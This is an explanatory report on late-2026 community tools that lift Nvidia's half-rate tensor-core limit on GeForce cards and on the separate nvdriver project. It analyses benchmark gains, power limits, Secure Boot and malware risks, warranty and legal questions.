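According to Olšan, the limit restricts how often the chip sends instructions to its tensor cores. Lifting it halves the wait between instructions that accumulate in FP32. The tensor cores do the same arithmetic for each instruction as before, and the chip's clock speed doesn't need to change.

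The size of the effect on the RTX 4090 fits this explanation. The card's peak tensor rate rose by a factor of 2.00, as switching a setting from half speed to full speed would produce. Overclocking, which means running a chip above its official clock speed, normally adds a few per cent, and it would also speed up the unrestricted kinds of arithmetic.

The card's results also apparently stay the same. According to the *gpu-unlock* summary, the project states that they are identical to the last bit before and after the unlock. If so, the tool isn't gaining speed by secretly switching programs to FP16 accumulation, which GeForce cards already run at full rate, because FP16 totals round differently and some results would have changed. The claim is the project's own, but any owner can check it by running the same calculation before and after the unlock.

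### What stays the same

The unlock requires no physical changes to the card and leaves Nvidia's original VBIOS in place. The VBIOS therefore still passes the signature check that had stopped people from editing the firmware of RTX 30 and 40 cards.

The tool also leaves Nvidia's driver unmodified. ソフトアンテナ suggests that this is one reason for the tool's popularity, because owners can update the driver without patching it again. This works only as long as Nvidia doesn't release a driver that resets or checks the speed setting.

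Olšan writes that the change lasts only until the computer restarts, so a mistake in the settings would not leave the card permanently unusable. Once installed, gpu-unlock makes the change again at every start, so the owner may never notice that it is temporary. If the owner removes the tool, the card goes back to half rate the next time the computer starts.

The limit can also return without a restart. According to ソフトアンテナ, gpu-unlock has to restore the faster setting when a computer wakes from sleep, which takes about a second, and it doesn't support hibernation. Laptops often switch off their separate graphics chip when nothing is using it. The *gpu-unlock* summary warns that the limit can then return without any message, so the owner might not realize the card is running at half rate again.

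In October, all three tools required Linux. Other developers had made a few experimental Windows versions, and on 2 November Huculak (2026) reported in *Your NVIDIA GPU may have more AI performance to give on Windows* a tool for Linux and Windows that starts from a USB stick.

### Was it a "firmware exploit"?

Tom's Hardware called the unlock a "firmware exploit" in its headline and opening sentence, and credited the news to the hardware site VideoCardz. Most other outlets described it differently. TechSpot and HardverFokusz.hu wrote that the tool rewrites registers and needs no new VBIOS or modified driver. *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (2026), from the French site Le Comptoir du Hardware, refers to "software modifications".

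In computer security, an exploit uses a mistake in a system to get past its protections. If the unlock depends on a mistake in Nvidia's firmware, Nvidia has a security flaw to fix, and people might be able to use the same flaw for other purposes. If it only changes a setting that Nvidia left open to any software with kernel access, there may be no flaw.

All the detailed accounts agree that the "firmware exploit" does not change the VBIOS stored on the card. Despite the term, owners do not install altered firmware, unlike some who used the VBIOS tools of 2023.

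Firmware does play some part, however. ソフトアンテナ mentions that the installation downloads firmware, and the *gpu-unlock* summary says the tool needs to know a driver version only so that it can extract firmware from that driver. Neither explains what the firmware is for. It might do something routine, such as helping to restart the card after the reset. But a tool that only wrote to a few open registers wouldn't obviously need firmware, so Tom's Hardware may have had a technical reason for the phrase that the shorter reports left out.

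Olšan writes that either a control unit in the chip or its firmware imposes the limit. If the firmware does, the unlock overrides a firmware setting, and that doesn't require a security flaw.

Neither TechSpot nor HardverFokusz.hu mentions a vulnerability in Nvidia's products, or a developer reporting one to the company, as security researchers normally do when they find a flaw. This omission is only weak evidence that no flaw was involved, since both articles are short and mainly about speed. The published descriptions support calling the unlock a change to the card's registers during startup. The press reports do not provide the evidence of a specific flaw needed to call it an "exploit".

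## What the tests measured

The unlock doubles the peak tensor rate of an RTX 4090, but complete AI programs gain much less, and many gain nothing. The largest improvement in the project and press reports is just under 59%, for an image generator on an RTX 3090 Ti.

The table lists results for the tensor cores alone and for whole matrix multiplications, all with FP32 accumulation. The results come from the projects' GitHub pages, owners of the cards and the post on X that Harper quoted. TechSpot, TweakPC's *RTX 3090 Ti GPU-Unlock bringt 80 % mehr Performance in Tensor-Core-Compute* (2026) and the Korean forum summary *gpu-unlock* report most of them.

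| Card | Test | Before (TFLOPS) | After (TFLOPS) | Gain | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Peak tensor rate, FP16 | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% | gpu-unlock-ada project |
| RTX 4090 | Matrix multiplication | not given | not given | 12–34% | One independent owner |
| RTX 4080 | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 104 | 193 | 87% | gpu-unlock users |
| RTX 3090 Ti at 450 W | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% | Zagitta |
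| RTX 3090 Ti at 450 W | Matrix multiplication, TF32 | 42.6 | 82.6 | 94% | Zagitta |
| RTX 3090 Ti at 450 W | Matrix multiplication, FP16 | 87.5 | 118.4 | 35% | Zagitta |
| RTX 3090 | Matrix multiplication in PyTorch | 73.0 | 122.8 | 68% | Not named |
| RTX 3090 | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 75 | 125 | 65% | gpu-unlock users |
| RTX 3080 Ti at 315 W | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 71.6 | 114.0 | 59% | gpu-unlock project |
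| RTX 3080 Ti at 315 W | Matrix multiplication, TF32 | 35.7 | 65.3 | 83% | gpu-unlock project |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) at 320 W | Matrix multiplication, FP16 and BF16 | about 65 | 110–113 | 70–74% | gpu-unlock project |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 27 | 51 | 87% | gpu-unlock users |
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16, type of test not given | 59.9 | 111 | 85% | Not named |
| RTX 2080 Ti (22 GB) | Matrix multiplication, FP16 | not given | not given | 36–64% | nlzy |

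The users' percentages differ by a point or two from what their rounded TFLOPS figures give.

### From peak rate to matrix multiplication

The RTX 4090's 331.6 TFLOPS is the rate at which the card can issue tensor instructions, as JustAResearcher, the developer of gpu-unlock-ada, says in the project's documentation. The figures from before and after the unlock imply the same clock speed, 2.53 GHz, so the entire gain came from doing twice as much work per cycle.

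An independent owner's RTX 4090 gained only 12% to 34% on whole matrix multiplications. The *gpu-unlock* summary lists a larger gain for the card's BF16 matrix multiplication, from 165 to 329 TFLOPS, but marks it as the theoretical maximum. It adds that an RTX 4090 hits its default power limit before large multiplications reach that maximum. The 329 TFLOPS figure is probably a peak rate too, because at the card's official clock speed it would mean that the tensor cores were busy 99.6% of the time.

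The same problem may explain the two very different results for the RTX 2080 Ti. The post on X reports 111 TFLOPS, which is 98% of the card's official peak and would be unusually high for a matrix-multiply test. The post describes only its RTX 3090 result as a matrix test. The 36% to 64% gain that nlzy reported is a safer guide to what to expect from the card in practice.

nlzy's gains varied with the size of the matrices, and a short calculation shows why size matters. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. In a 16-bit format, the two inputs and the result together fill 6n² bytes. If the card moves each number to or from memory only once, it does n/3 operations per byte. The RTX 4090's thresholds of about 164 operations per byte for any gain and 328 for a full doubling therefore correspond to matrices with roughly 490 and 980 rows. The thresholds for an RTX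 2080 Ti are lower, but small matrices gain less on that card for the same reason. They may also contain too little work to keep all the processor blocks busy.

In Zagitta's matrix test, an RTX 3090 Ti reached 87.5 TFLOPS before the unlock, although Nvidia lists its peak as 80. This is possible because Nvidia's figure assumes a clock speed of 1.86 GHz, and GeForce cards run faster than their official clock when they have power and cooling to spare. To reach 87.5 TFLOPS, the card must have averaged at least 2.03 GHz. The 157.4 TFLOPS it reached after the unlock requires only 1.83 GHz. Either the tensor cores spent more time waiting after the unlock, or the card had to lower its clock speed.

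### Power limits

A graphics card lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. Tensor cores that do twice as many multiplications per cycle use more power, so an unlocked card reaches the limit sooner, and the lower clock speed cancels part of the gain.

TweakPC lists the wattage for three of the RTX 30 cards. To show how much this matters, the table gives each card's BF16 result divided by its wattage.

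| Card | Power | TFLOPS per watt, before | TFLOPS per watt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 Ti | 450 W | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 315 W | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 320 W | 0.20 | 0.34–0.35 |

After the unlock, the cards all do about 0.35 TFLOPS per watt, despite their differences in size and price. Their speed is now almost proportional to their power limit, as it would be if power were the main constraint. The RTX 3090's 122.8 TFLOPS is also 0.35 per watt if it ran at its default limit of 350 watts, but the post on X doesn't include the power setting.

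This would explain why the RTX 3080 Ti gained only 59% in BF16. It has 80 processor blocks to the RTX 3080's 68, but had slightly less power available in this test. The gain might be larger at the card's default limit of 350 watts.

TF32 gained more than BF16 on both cards with figures. Tensor cores do half as many multiplications per cycle in TF32, so they probably use less power and can run at a higher clock speed.

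The 35% gain for FP16 on the RTX 3090 Ti is harder to explain, and neither TweakPC nor TechSpot gives a reason. The test software may have picked a routine poorly suited to FP16 on that card. FP16 also presumably uses more power than BF16, because its numbers have three more mantissa bits and multiplying them takes more circuitry. But that should have reduced the FP16 gain on the RTX 3080 too, and the RTX 3080 gained 70% to 74% in both formats.

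Power also does not fully explain the RTX 4090's gain of 12% to 34%. The users' RTX 4080 result of 193 TFLOPS works out to 0.60 TFLOPS per watt at that card's default limit of 320 watts. An equally efficient RTX 4090 would reach about 270 TFLOPS at 450 watts, a gain of more than 60%. The owner of the RTX 4090 may have set a lower power limit, or the RTX 4080 result may be closer to a peak rate than to the result of an ordinary matrix test, since it is 99% of that card's official peak.

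Doing more work at the same power also saves electricity. If an RTX 3090 Ti draws 450 watts both before and after the unlock, an hour of BF16 matrix multiplication at the old speed uses 0.45 kilowatt-hours. After an 80% speed-up, the same work takes 33 minutes and uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours. The saving is smaller if the card drew less power before the unlock.

### Complete programs

People who run AI models at home care about how long it takes to generate a picture or an answer, or to train a model. The *gpu-unlock* summary gives ranges from many users' reports, and press reports add a few individual results.

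| Work | Gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, three BF16 models | 56–59% | One user's RTX 3090 Ti |
| Image generation, one INT8 model | 0.3% | The same RTX 3090 Ti |
| Image generation, SDXL and similar models | 30–55% | gpu-unlock users |
| Fine-tuning in BF16 | 25–50% | gpu-unlock users |
| Reading a prompt, 16-bit arithmetic | 25–55% | gpu-unlock users |
| Reading a prompt in vLLM | 33% | One user's RTX 3090 |
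| Reading a prompt, card not given | 14–36% | TechSpot |
| Compressed chatbot models in llama.cpp or Ollama | 0–15% | gpu-unlock users |
| Writing an answer | none | gpu-unlock users |

In the most informative of these tests, reported by TweakPC, a user ran four image-generation workloads in ComfyUI on an RTX 3090 Ti before and after the unlock. In BF16, throughput rose by 58.6% for MOSS-Image, 57.2% for Qwen-Image 2.1 Turbo and 56.1% for Z-Image Turbo. A picture that used to take a minute would now take about 38 seconds. Throughput rose by only 0.3% for MOSS-Image in INT8, a format that the half-rate limit doesn't affect.

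The INT8 run works as a control, because a higher clock speed, a newer driver or a cooler room would have sped it up as well. Its 0.3% change also suggests that results vary little from run to run, so gains of more than 56% are far too large to be chance. The pictures were the same before and after the unlock, which gives some outside support to the project's claim that it doesn't change results.

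For language models, the number format a program multiplies in matters more than the one it stores the weights in. AWQ and GPTQ compress weights, usually to 4 bits each, but programs that use them generally convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so they benefit from the unlock when reading a prompt. Models that multiply directly in INT8 or INT4 don't benefit. llama.cpp and Ollama, which many people use to run chatbots at home, often do much of their multiplication in integers, which probably explains why they gain at most 15%.

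TechSpot's range for reading prompts, 14% to 36%, is lower than the 25% to 55% in the *gpu-unlock* summary. The tests may have used different cards, models and prompt lengths. The vLLM result, 33% on an RTX 3090, is within both ranges.

The users gave a range of 25% to 50% for the speed gain in fine-tuning, but no individual result is as detailed as the one for image generation. The range covers full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A 50% gain would cut a nine-hour run to six hours, and a 25% gain would cut it to just over seven.

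TweakPC found no evidence that the unlock raises frame rates or shortens DLSS processing time, and Harper and TechSpot both tell gamers not to expect a difference. None of them presents a before-and-after test of a game, but they are very likely right, because games do little tensor work with FP32 accumulation.

### Programs that spend only part of their time on matrix multiplication

An AI program also loads data, applies simple functions to long lists of numbers and waits for the computer's main processor. The unlock doesn't shorten any of these steps.

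Suppose a job takes 100 seconds and spends 50 of them on matrix multiplications that the limit slows. If the unlock doubles the speed of those multiplications, they take 25 seconds. The rest of the job takes 50 seconds as before, so the total falls to 75 seconds and the job runs 1.33 times as fast. Even if the multiplications took no time, the job would still take 50 seconds.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing. If a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast, then

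speed-up of the whole program = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 2, the whole program runs 1.43 times as fast. The *gpu-unlock* summary also gives this example. For the program to run twice as fast, p would have to be 1 and s would have to be 2, but power limits usually keep s below 2.

The formula can also be used to calculate the share of time spent on affected work from a measured speedup. Zagitta's RTX 3090 Ti multiplied BF16 matrices 1.80 times as fast after the unlock. If the ComfyUI user's card behaved the same way, the three BF16 image models must have spent 81% to 83% of their time on affected work. That is plausible because image models refine a picture in repeated passes, each consisting mostly of large matrix multiplications. For the vLLM user's RTX 3090, a matrix gain of 68% and a prompt-reading gain of 33% imply a share of about 61%.

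The *gpu-unlock* summary reports a gain of 50% to 60% for attention routines, the part of a language or image model that compares each token or image patch with the others. These routines do a lot of multiplication that the unlock speeds up, but they also compute exponentials outside the tensor cores, where the unlock has no effect.

If the independently tested RTX 4090 ran matrix multiplications at most 34% faster, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 34% for a program that does nothing else and about 18% for one that spends 60% of its time on them. On a card that behaves like that one, the doubled peak rate would not halve the length of a training run.

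### Why chatbots write no faster

Users saw no change in how fast a chatbot writes, because memory bandwidth limits that speed. With a model of 8 billion 16-bit weights, an RTX 4090 takes about 16 milliseconds per token to read the weights. The arithmetic takes only 0.1 milliseconds at half rate and 0.05 at full rate.

The card reads weights and does arithmetic at the same time, so the arithmetic is finished by the time the next weights arrive. Even if the card did all the reading first and all the arithmetic afterwards, the unlock would raise its speed only from 62.6 to 62.8 tokens per second. Storing the weights in 4 bits cuts the reading time to about 4 milliseconds, still far longer than the arithmetic takes.

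In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on an RTX 3090. The card read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote about 44 tokens per second. Bartlett was not testing the unlock, but these figures can be used to estimate how much time faster prompt reading would save.

At those speeds, reading the prompt takes 2.7 seconds and writing a 500-token answer takes 11.4. If the unlock made reading 33% faster, the total would fall from 14.0 seconds to 13.4, a gain of about 5%. With a 50-token answer, such as a one-sentence summary of a long document, the total would fall from 3.8 seconds to 3.1, a gain of 21%. The unlock therefore helps most with long prompts and short answers.

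Bartlett's setup might gain even less. Reading 1,540 tokens per second with 27 billion weights takes about 83 trillion operations per second, more than the 73 to 75 trillion that RTX 3090 owners measured with FP32 accumulation before the unlock. So the software, llama.cpp, was probably using integer arithmetic, which already runs at full rate.

The unlock can speed up text generation when a card serves many people at once, because the card can use each weight it reads for every conversation. With 16-bit weights, each conversation adds about one operation per byte read. An RTX 4090 would therefore have to generate about 164 answers at the same time before the half-rate limit slowed it down. A busy server could do that with a small model, but someone chatting with a model at home will generate far fewer at once.

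### Who ran the tests

Most of the matrix results come from the developers, who have an interest in impressive numbers. But their main claim is easy to check against Nvidia's specifications, which list the same chips at full rate in workstation cards. A gain of much more than 100% would be implausible, and no developer reported one. Developers also reported some of the weaker results, including Zagitta's 35% for FP16 and nlzy's 36% for one matrix size.

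Small samples are a bigger problem. The 12% to 34% range for the RTX 4090 comes from one card, and so do nlzy's results and the ComfyUI test. Cards of the same model differ in cooling, power limit and chip quality, all of which affect how fast an unlocked card can run. The reports don't include the number of runs or a margin of error.

The users' results cover more cards but are less consistent. The *gpu-unlock* summary says they come from compatibility reports by owners with different test setups and power settings, and advises people to measure performance on their own work. Owners who saw a large gain may also have been more likely to send in a report. These figures, dated 1 December 2026, are the newest in this report, but they don't replace a controlled test in which one reviewer compares several cards of each model at fixed power limits.

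TweakPC reports that an RTX 3080 Ti with 20 gigabytes of memory, an unusual version that Nvidia supplied to computer makers, ran BF16 no faster after the unlock, even though the tool displayed a success message. The cause is unknown. Because the message doesn't prove that a card is faster, owners can check by timing the same job before and after the unlock.

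## November and December 2026: Windows tools, user risks and Nvidia's position

Most people with a GeForce card use Windows, but the October tools required Linux, apart from a few experimental ports. Around the end of the month, a developer known as physicsdolphin published NV UEFI Unlocker, an open-source tool that lifts the half-rate limit. It works with both Windows and Linux because it finishes running before the operating system starts.

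### NV UEFI Unlocker

UEFI is the motherboard firmware that prepares a computer's hardware at startup and then loads Windows or Linux, but it can run small programs first. NV UEFI Unlocker, one of these programs, runs from a USB stick and changes the card's speed setting. Windows then loads with Nvidia's normal driver. Downing covered the tool on 1 November in Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*.

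The new tool is easier to try than a Linux kernel module but less convenient for regular use. As ソフトアンテナ's *NVIDIA GeForceのAI性能制限を解除する「nv-uefi-unlocker」が登場、FP16性能は最大65％向上* explains, the change disappears when the computer loses power. gpu-unlock reapplies it automatically at every start, but users of the new tool have to rerun it themselves.

Huculak (2026) reports in *Windows 11 users can unlock more AI performance on NVIDIA RTX* that physicsdolphin combined several earlier unlocking techniques into one automated program. It supports desktop and laptop cards from the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, although some RTX 20 models have known problems. It does not support RTX 50 cards. The project also lists the older GTX 16 series as theoretically compatible, but it is unclear what those cards would gain, because Nvidia sold them without tensor cores.

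| Test | Gain | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2070, from 36 to 63 TFLOPS | 75% | HardverFokusz.hu |
| RTX 4060 Laptop, FP16 | 65% | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 3080, SDXL image generation in ComfyUI | 28.8% | HardverFokusz.hu |
| Image and video generation, several tests | 14–75% | Huculak |
| Single operations in DirectML, a Windows AI interface | up to 94% | Huculak |
| Language model reading a prompt | up to 19% | Huculak |
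| Language model writing an answer | about 5% | Huculak |

physicsdolphin owns the RTX 4060 Laptop and made the measurements that Huculak lists. The RTX 2070 and RTX 3080 results come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Jelentős AI-gyorsítás Nvidia kártyákon moddal* (2026), which does not name the tester.

The RTX 2070 result is believable. The card has 36 processor blocks, so 36 TFLOPS at half rate requires an average clock speed of at least 1.95 GHz, and 63 TFLOPS at full rate requires 1.71 GHz. Zagitta's RTX 3090 Ti followed the same pattern, probably because of its power limit. Laptop cards have much lower power limits than desktop cards, which would help explain why the RTX 4060 Laptop gained 65% rather than 100%.

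Some of the developer's other figures are harder to accept. Huculak reports that tensor throughput in FP16, BF16 and TF32 rose to as much as 2.6 times the original. Going from half rate to full rate can only double throughput at a given clock speed, so the card must also have run at a higher clock speed or spent less time idle after the unlock, or the tool must have changed something else. Huculak doesn't explain the difference. The 5% gain in writing speed is also odd, because memory bandwidth normally limits that speed. It comes from a test on two graphics cards with a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Huculak warns against applying the language-model results to other computers.

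The FP8 result is more useful. physicsdolphin reports up to 1.9 times the original throughput in FP8, which only the RTX 40 series supports of the three generations. Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about whether the half-rate limit covers FP8 on those cards, and users of gpu-unlock had seen no gain from FP8 models. A near-doubling suggests that the limit does cover FP8 and that gpu-unlock had not lifted that part of it. One developer's measurement doesn't settle the question, but any RTX 40 owner could repeat it.

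### nvdriver, a separate project

A month later, a second program, nvdriver, attracted similar headlines. It is an unofficial replacement for part of Nvidia's Linux driver, meant to remove restrictions that Nvidia enforces in software. It is not a version of gpu-unlock. No published account lists the half-rate limit among the restrictions it removes, and its developers did most of their testing on a card that never had that limit.

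Eric Hartford, known for the Dolphin series of language models, leads the project. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* dates the first release to 29 November. *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that Hartford started the work because Nvidia's open-source kernel module excludes his Tesla V100, a 2017 data-centre card based on the Volta chip design.

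Hartford worked out how Nvidia's driver behaves by reverse engineering it, that is, by studying the finished program. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped analyse the driver's calls. The new code is mostly in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors.

Nvidia's driver has a part that runs inside the Linux kernel and a set of libraries that AI programs call. nvdriver replaces only the kernel part. It still needs Nvidia's libraries and firmware, so it doesn't give users a fully open-source system, as Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) points out. Because it keeps those libraries, existing programs should run without changes, including those that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on graphics cards.

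The restrictions that nvdriver is meant to remove include:

- a block on direct data transfers between two GeForce cards
- a cap on how many videos a GeForce card can encode at once
- a licence check for sharing one card among several virtual computers
- a refusal to run CUDA programs on Nvidia's former mining cards

Bartlett, who also measured prompt and writing speeds on an RTX 3090, notes in the InsiderLLM article that most of these unlocks are earlier community work that Hartford has credited and gathered into one driver.

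#### Claimed support and tested support

nvdriver nominally covers nine generations of Nvidia chips, from Maxwell (2014) to the new Rubin design. Bartlett read the code, documentation and problem reports without installing the driver, and found that the developers had confirmed only the V100 on real hardware. For every other generation, they had compared their code with Nvidia's in a processor emulator, without a graphics card. The table shows what people had reported from actual cards by 1 December.

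| Card | Chip design | Result with nvdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla V100, server module | Volta | Works; all the project's benchmarks come from this version |
| Tesla V100, plug-in card | Volta | Works at normal memory speed; hangs and gives invalid results at the raised speed |
| RTX 3090 | Ampere | Runs CUDA programs; one kind of direct transfer between cards froze the computer |
| RTX 3080 Laptop | Ampere | Driver accepts the card but doesn't get it working |
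| One Ada and one Turing chip | Ada, Turing | Card's firmware doesn't start |
| Tesla P100 | Pascal | Gets partway through startup |
| CMP 90HX mining card | Ampere | Fails during startup |

These reports cover only two days, and the project was changing quickly. Linuxiac writes that version 0.2, released on 1 December, improved startup on several generations. Two days later, SecurityDog counted only three tested cards on the project's page for the four generations from Turing to Blackwell, including an RTX 3090 and an RTX 4060.

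#### Where the V100's extra speed comes from

Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, reported a 26% gain in memory bandwidth on the V100. In the project's tests, bandwidth rose from 822 to 1,042 gigabytes per second, FP16 matrix multiplication became 9.7% faster, and the chatbot program llama.cpp read prompts 12.3% faster.

Almost all of this comes from a faster memory clock, which nvdriver raises by 26%, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. SecurityDog reports that without this change, the new driver is about as fast as Nvidia's. HardverFokusz.hu gives the project's range as 95% to 123% of the official driver's speed, so some tests ran slower.

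Hartford's documentation describes the lower memory speed as a cap and the higher one as the factory specification of the V100S. Bartlett objects that the V100S is a different product. Nvidia rates the V100 at 900 gigabytes per second and the later V100S at 1,134. The two use the same chip, but a V100 running at V100S memory speed is overclocked.

Lifting the half-rate limit leaves the clock speeds alone, but nvdriver raises the memory speed by default on every V100 in the computer. Some memory chips may not manage the higher speed. nvdriver can lower it after certain errors, but Bartlett points out that the user's job has already failed by then.

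#### The Windows version

Some reports wrongly suggested that nvdriver already ran on Windows. Jakobi reported in *NVDRIVER-Windows* on 5 December that the developers had started a separate Windows project, which was still at the planning stage and had nothing for users to install. They plan to support games as well as AI, so they will need to reproduce how Nvidia's driver handles several graphics interfaces. Jakobi expects this to take considerably longer than the Linux work.

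A day later, Borja (2026) reported on the project in *Windows is getting the open-source Nvidia GPU driver* and called it a fork, a copy of a program that developers develop separately from the original. Borja didn't expect it to replace Nvidia's driver soon. NV UEFI Unlocker was still the relevant tool for Windows users who wanted to lift the half-rate limit.

### Can the unlock damage a card?

The developers of the October tools disagree about whether the unlock could damage a card. According to TechSpot, Zagitta considers damage very unlikely because the card's normal throttling and power management stay active. nlzy warns in the documentation for turing-unlock that tensor cores at full load use enough power to put the hardware at risk.

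The available evidence mostly supports Zagitta. Test results suggest that unlocked RTX 30 cards slow down when they reach their power limits, as they should. The manufacturer designs the cooler and the power circuits for that limit, whatever arithmetic the chip is doing. Nvidia also runs the same chips at full rate in its workstation cards.

But a workstation card is an imperfect comparison, because an RTX 4090 may draw 150 watts more than an RTX 6000 Ada and can therefore push more power through the same tensor cores. Power management also works with averages and needs time to react, so a sudden burst of tensor work could cause a brief peak in current. Nobody has published measurements of such peaks on unlocked cards.

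A card's age and condition also affect the risk. An RTX 2080 Ti may be eight years old, with dried-out thermal paste and worn fans, and the 22-gigabyte version that nlzy tested has had its memory chips replaced by hand. A long training run would strain such a card even without the unlock. No press coverage up to early December describes a card damaged by the unlock. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but a few weeks of use can't show whether the unlock makes cards wear out sooner.

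### Secure Boot

HardverFokusz.hu reports that users of NV UEFI Unlocker have to switch off Secure Boot, the UEFI feature that blocks startup software without a trusted digital signature. Because users must run the tool again whenever the computer has been off, Secure Boot will in practice stay off.

Without Secure Boot, the computer will run any startup program it finds. An attacker who gains administrator rights, or has a few minutes alone with the machine, can install a bootkit, which is malware that loads before the operating system. A bootkit can interfere with antivirus software before the antivirus starts, which makes the bootkit hard to detect and remove.

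Secure Boot is not a complete defence. BlackLotus, a bootkit that the security company ESET described in 2023, used a known flaw to get past it on fully updated Windows 11 computers. But an attacker doesn't need such a flaw when Secure Boot is off.

Turning off Secure Boot can also cause more ordinary problems. Some online games, including *Battlefield 6*, require it as part of their anti-cheat protection, so a person who uses one computer for games and AI may have to choose between them. Windows may also require the recovery key for an encrypted disk after the setting is changed, and an owner who has lost that key could lose access to the files.

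### Low-level code from strangers

A user who installs an unlock must trust its developer a great deal. A Linux kernel module can read or change anything in the computer's memory. A UEFI program runs before Windows and its antivirus software, and could alter the files Windows starts from. nvdriver runs in the kernel as long as the computer is on, so a mistake in it can crash the machine or corrupt data even if its developers mean well.

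All these projects publish their source code, which makes it harder to hide malicious code. This protects users only if somebody competent reads the source and the program they install was built from it. A ready-made file from a video description or an unfamiliar copy of a project may contain malware. Bartlett notes that nvdriver's first release contained only source code, and contrasts it with the fake AI projects that InsiderLLM keeps finding on GitHub.

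Criminals exploited similar demand in February 2022 with a fake unlocker for Nvidia's earlier mining limiter. Called "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker", it promised to restore full mining speed by changing the card's VBIOS and driver. Users expected a genuine unlocker to need administrator rights and trigger antivirus warnings, so neither would have seemed suspicious. Fake versions of the 2026 tools can exploit the same expectation.

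gpu-unlock's popularity is a poor guide to safety. It has many GitHub stars, so some experienced programmers have probably looked at the code, but an impostor can copy the name and description within minutes. The safest choice is to use a separate computer for AI work that has no passwords or private files on it.

### Warranty

Many of the affected cards are already out of warranty. Manufacturers commonly cover graphics cards for about three years, and most RTX 20 and 30 cards are older than that. The risk of losing the warranty applies mainly to RTX 40 cards, some of which shops were still selling new in 2025.

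The unlock makes no permanent change to the card, so a manufacturer might find no trace of it on a returned one. The warranty may still not cover any damage, because warranties usually exclude faults caused by modification or by use outside the specification. A manufacturer could argue that the unlock is either, and an owner could reply that the card never exceeded its official power limit.

Buyers have some legal protection. In the United States, the Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act limits a manufacturer's ability to make a warranty depend on the use of its own parts or services, but the manufacturer can still refuse to pay for damage that a modification caused. In the European Union, the seller is responsible for faults that existed at delivery, and the law presumes that any fault appearing in the first year did so unless the seller proves otherwise. No manufacturer appears to have said how it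 would treat an unlocked card, and no dispute over one has become public.

### The law on technical limits

Owners may generally do what they like with hardware they have bought, but many countries restrict circumventing technical protections. The main American rule, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids distributing tools made mainly for that purpose, so developers face more legal risk than users.

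The half-rate limit does not fit this rule well, because it controls the speed of multiplication, which is not copyrighted. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer company tried to use the DMCA against a maker of chips for compatible toner cartridges. The appeals court was unconvinced, partly because anyone who bought the printer could already read its software. GeForce owners likewise already have access to everything their card runs.

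Nvidia could make a case under the DMCA, which might apply if an unlock gets past a protection that controls access to Nvidia's copyrighted firmware. Downing's November article describes NV UEFI Unlocker as getting around a protection in Nvidia's signed firmware, which gives some support to the phrase "firmware exploit" that Tom's Hardware used in October. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia is based, held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that circumvention can be illegal even when nobody infringes a copyright. No court seems to have decided whether a speed limit on a chip counts as an access control.

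A closer comparison is a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Datel sold software that let players cheat in PlayStation games by changing values held in memory while a game ran. The court ruled that this did not infringe the game's copyright, because the software did not change the game's code. An unlock also changes a value and leaves the stored firmware as it was. But the ruling did not deal with the EU's separate rules on circumvention tools, so it helps the developers without settling the question.

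nvdriver carries a greater legal risk than the unlocks. Nvidia charges companies for licences to share a card among virtual computers, and nvdriver is meant to bypass the check for those licences. Nvidia could point to a specific product that people were using without paying for it, which is a much simpler complaint than one about faster arithmetic.

How Hartford learned what to write could also matter, because Nvidia's GeForce driver licence forbids reverse engineering. EU law, however, lets people analyse a program to make other software work with it, whatever the licence says. Hartford calls nvdriver a "clean-room" project. Traditionally, this means one group studies the original program and describes it, and another group writes new code from that description without seeing the original. Courts have not decided whether the method still works if one AI model helps with both jobs.

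Nvidia's licence bars the use of its GeForce driver in data centres, and lifting the half-rate limit does not change that. A business that fills a data centre with unlocked cards could therefore break its contract with Nvidia even if the unlock itself is legal.

### Nvidia's response

As of 6 December 2026, Nvidia seems to have said nothing publicly about the unlock. Neither TechSpot nor Tom's Hardware quotes the company, and no later coverage mentions a statement. There are also no reports of a driver that blocks the tools or of legal action against a developer.

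gpu-unlock was still on GitHub on 1 December, six weeks after its first known appearance, and nvdriver was still there two days later. Nvidia therefore had not forced either project off the site, which companies can often do quickly with a copyright complaint. One possible obstacle is that nvdriver takes the firmware it needs from the user's copy of Nvidia's driver. If Hartford distributed that firmware directly, Nvidia could make an ordinary copyright complaint without having to rely on the rules about circumvention.

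Nvidia's silence does not mean it permits the unlock. It could be preparing a driver update to block it, or it may have decided that the unlock doesn't cost it enough to justify opposing it publicly. The affected cards are one to three generations behind the current RTX 50 series, and Nvidia earns nothing when someone resells an RTX 3090. A company that needs 48 gigabytes of memory on one card still has to buy a workstation model. But some people who would have replaced an RTX 4090 may now keep it.

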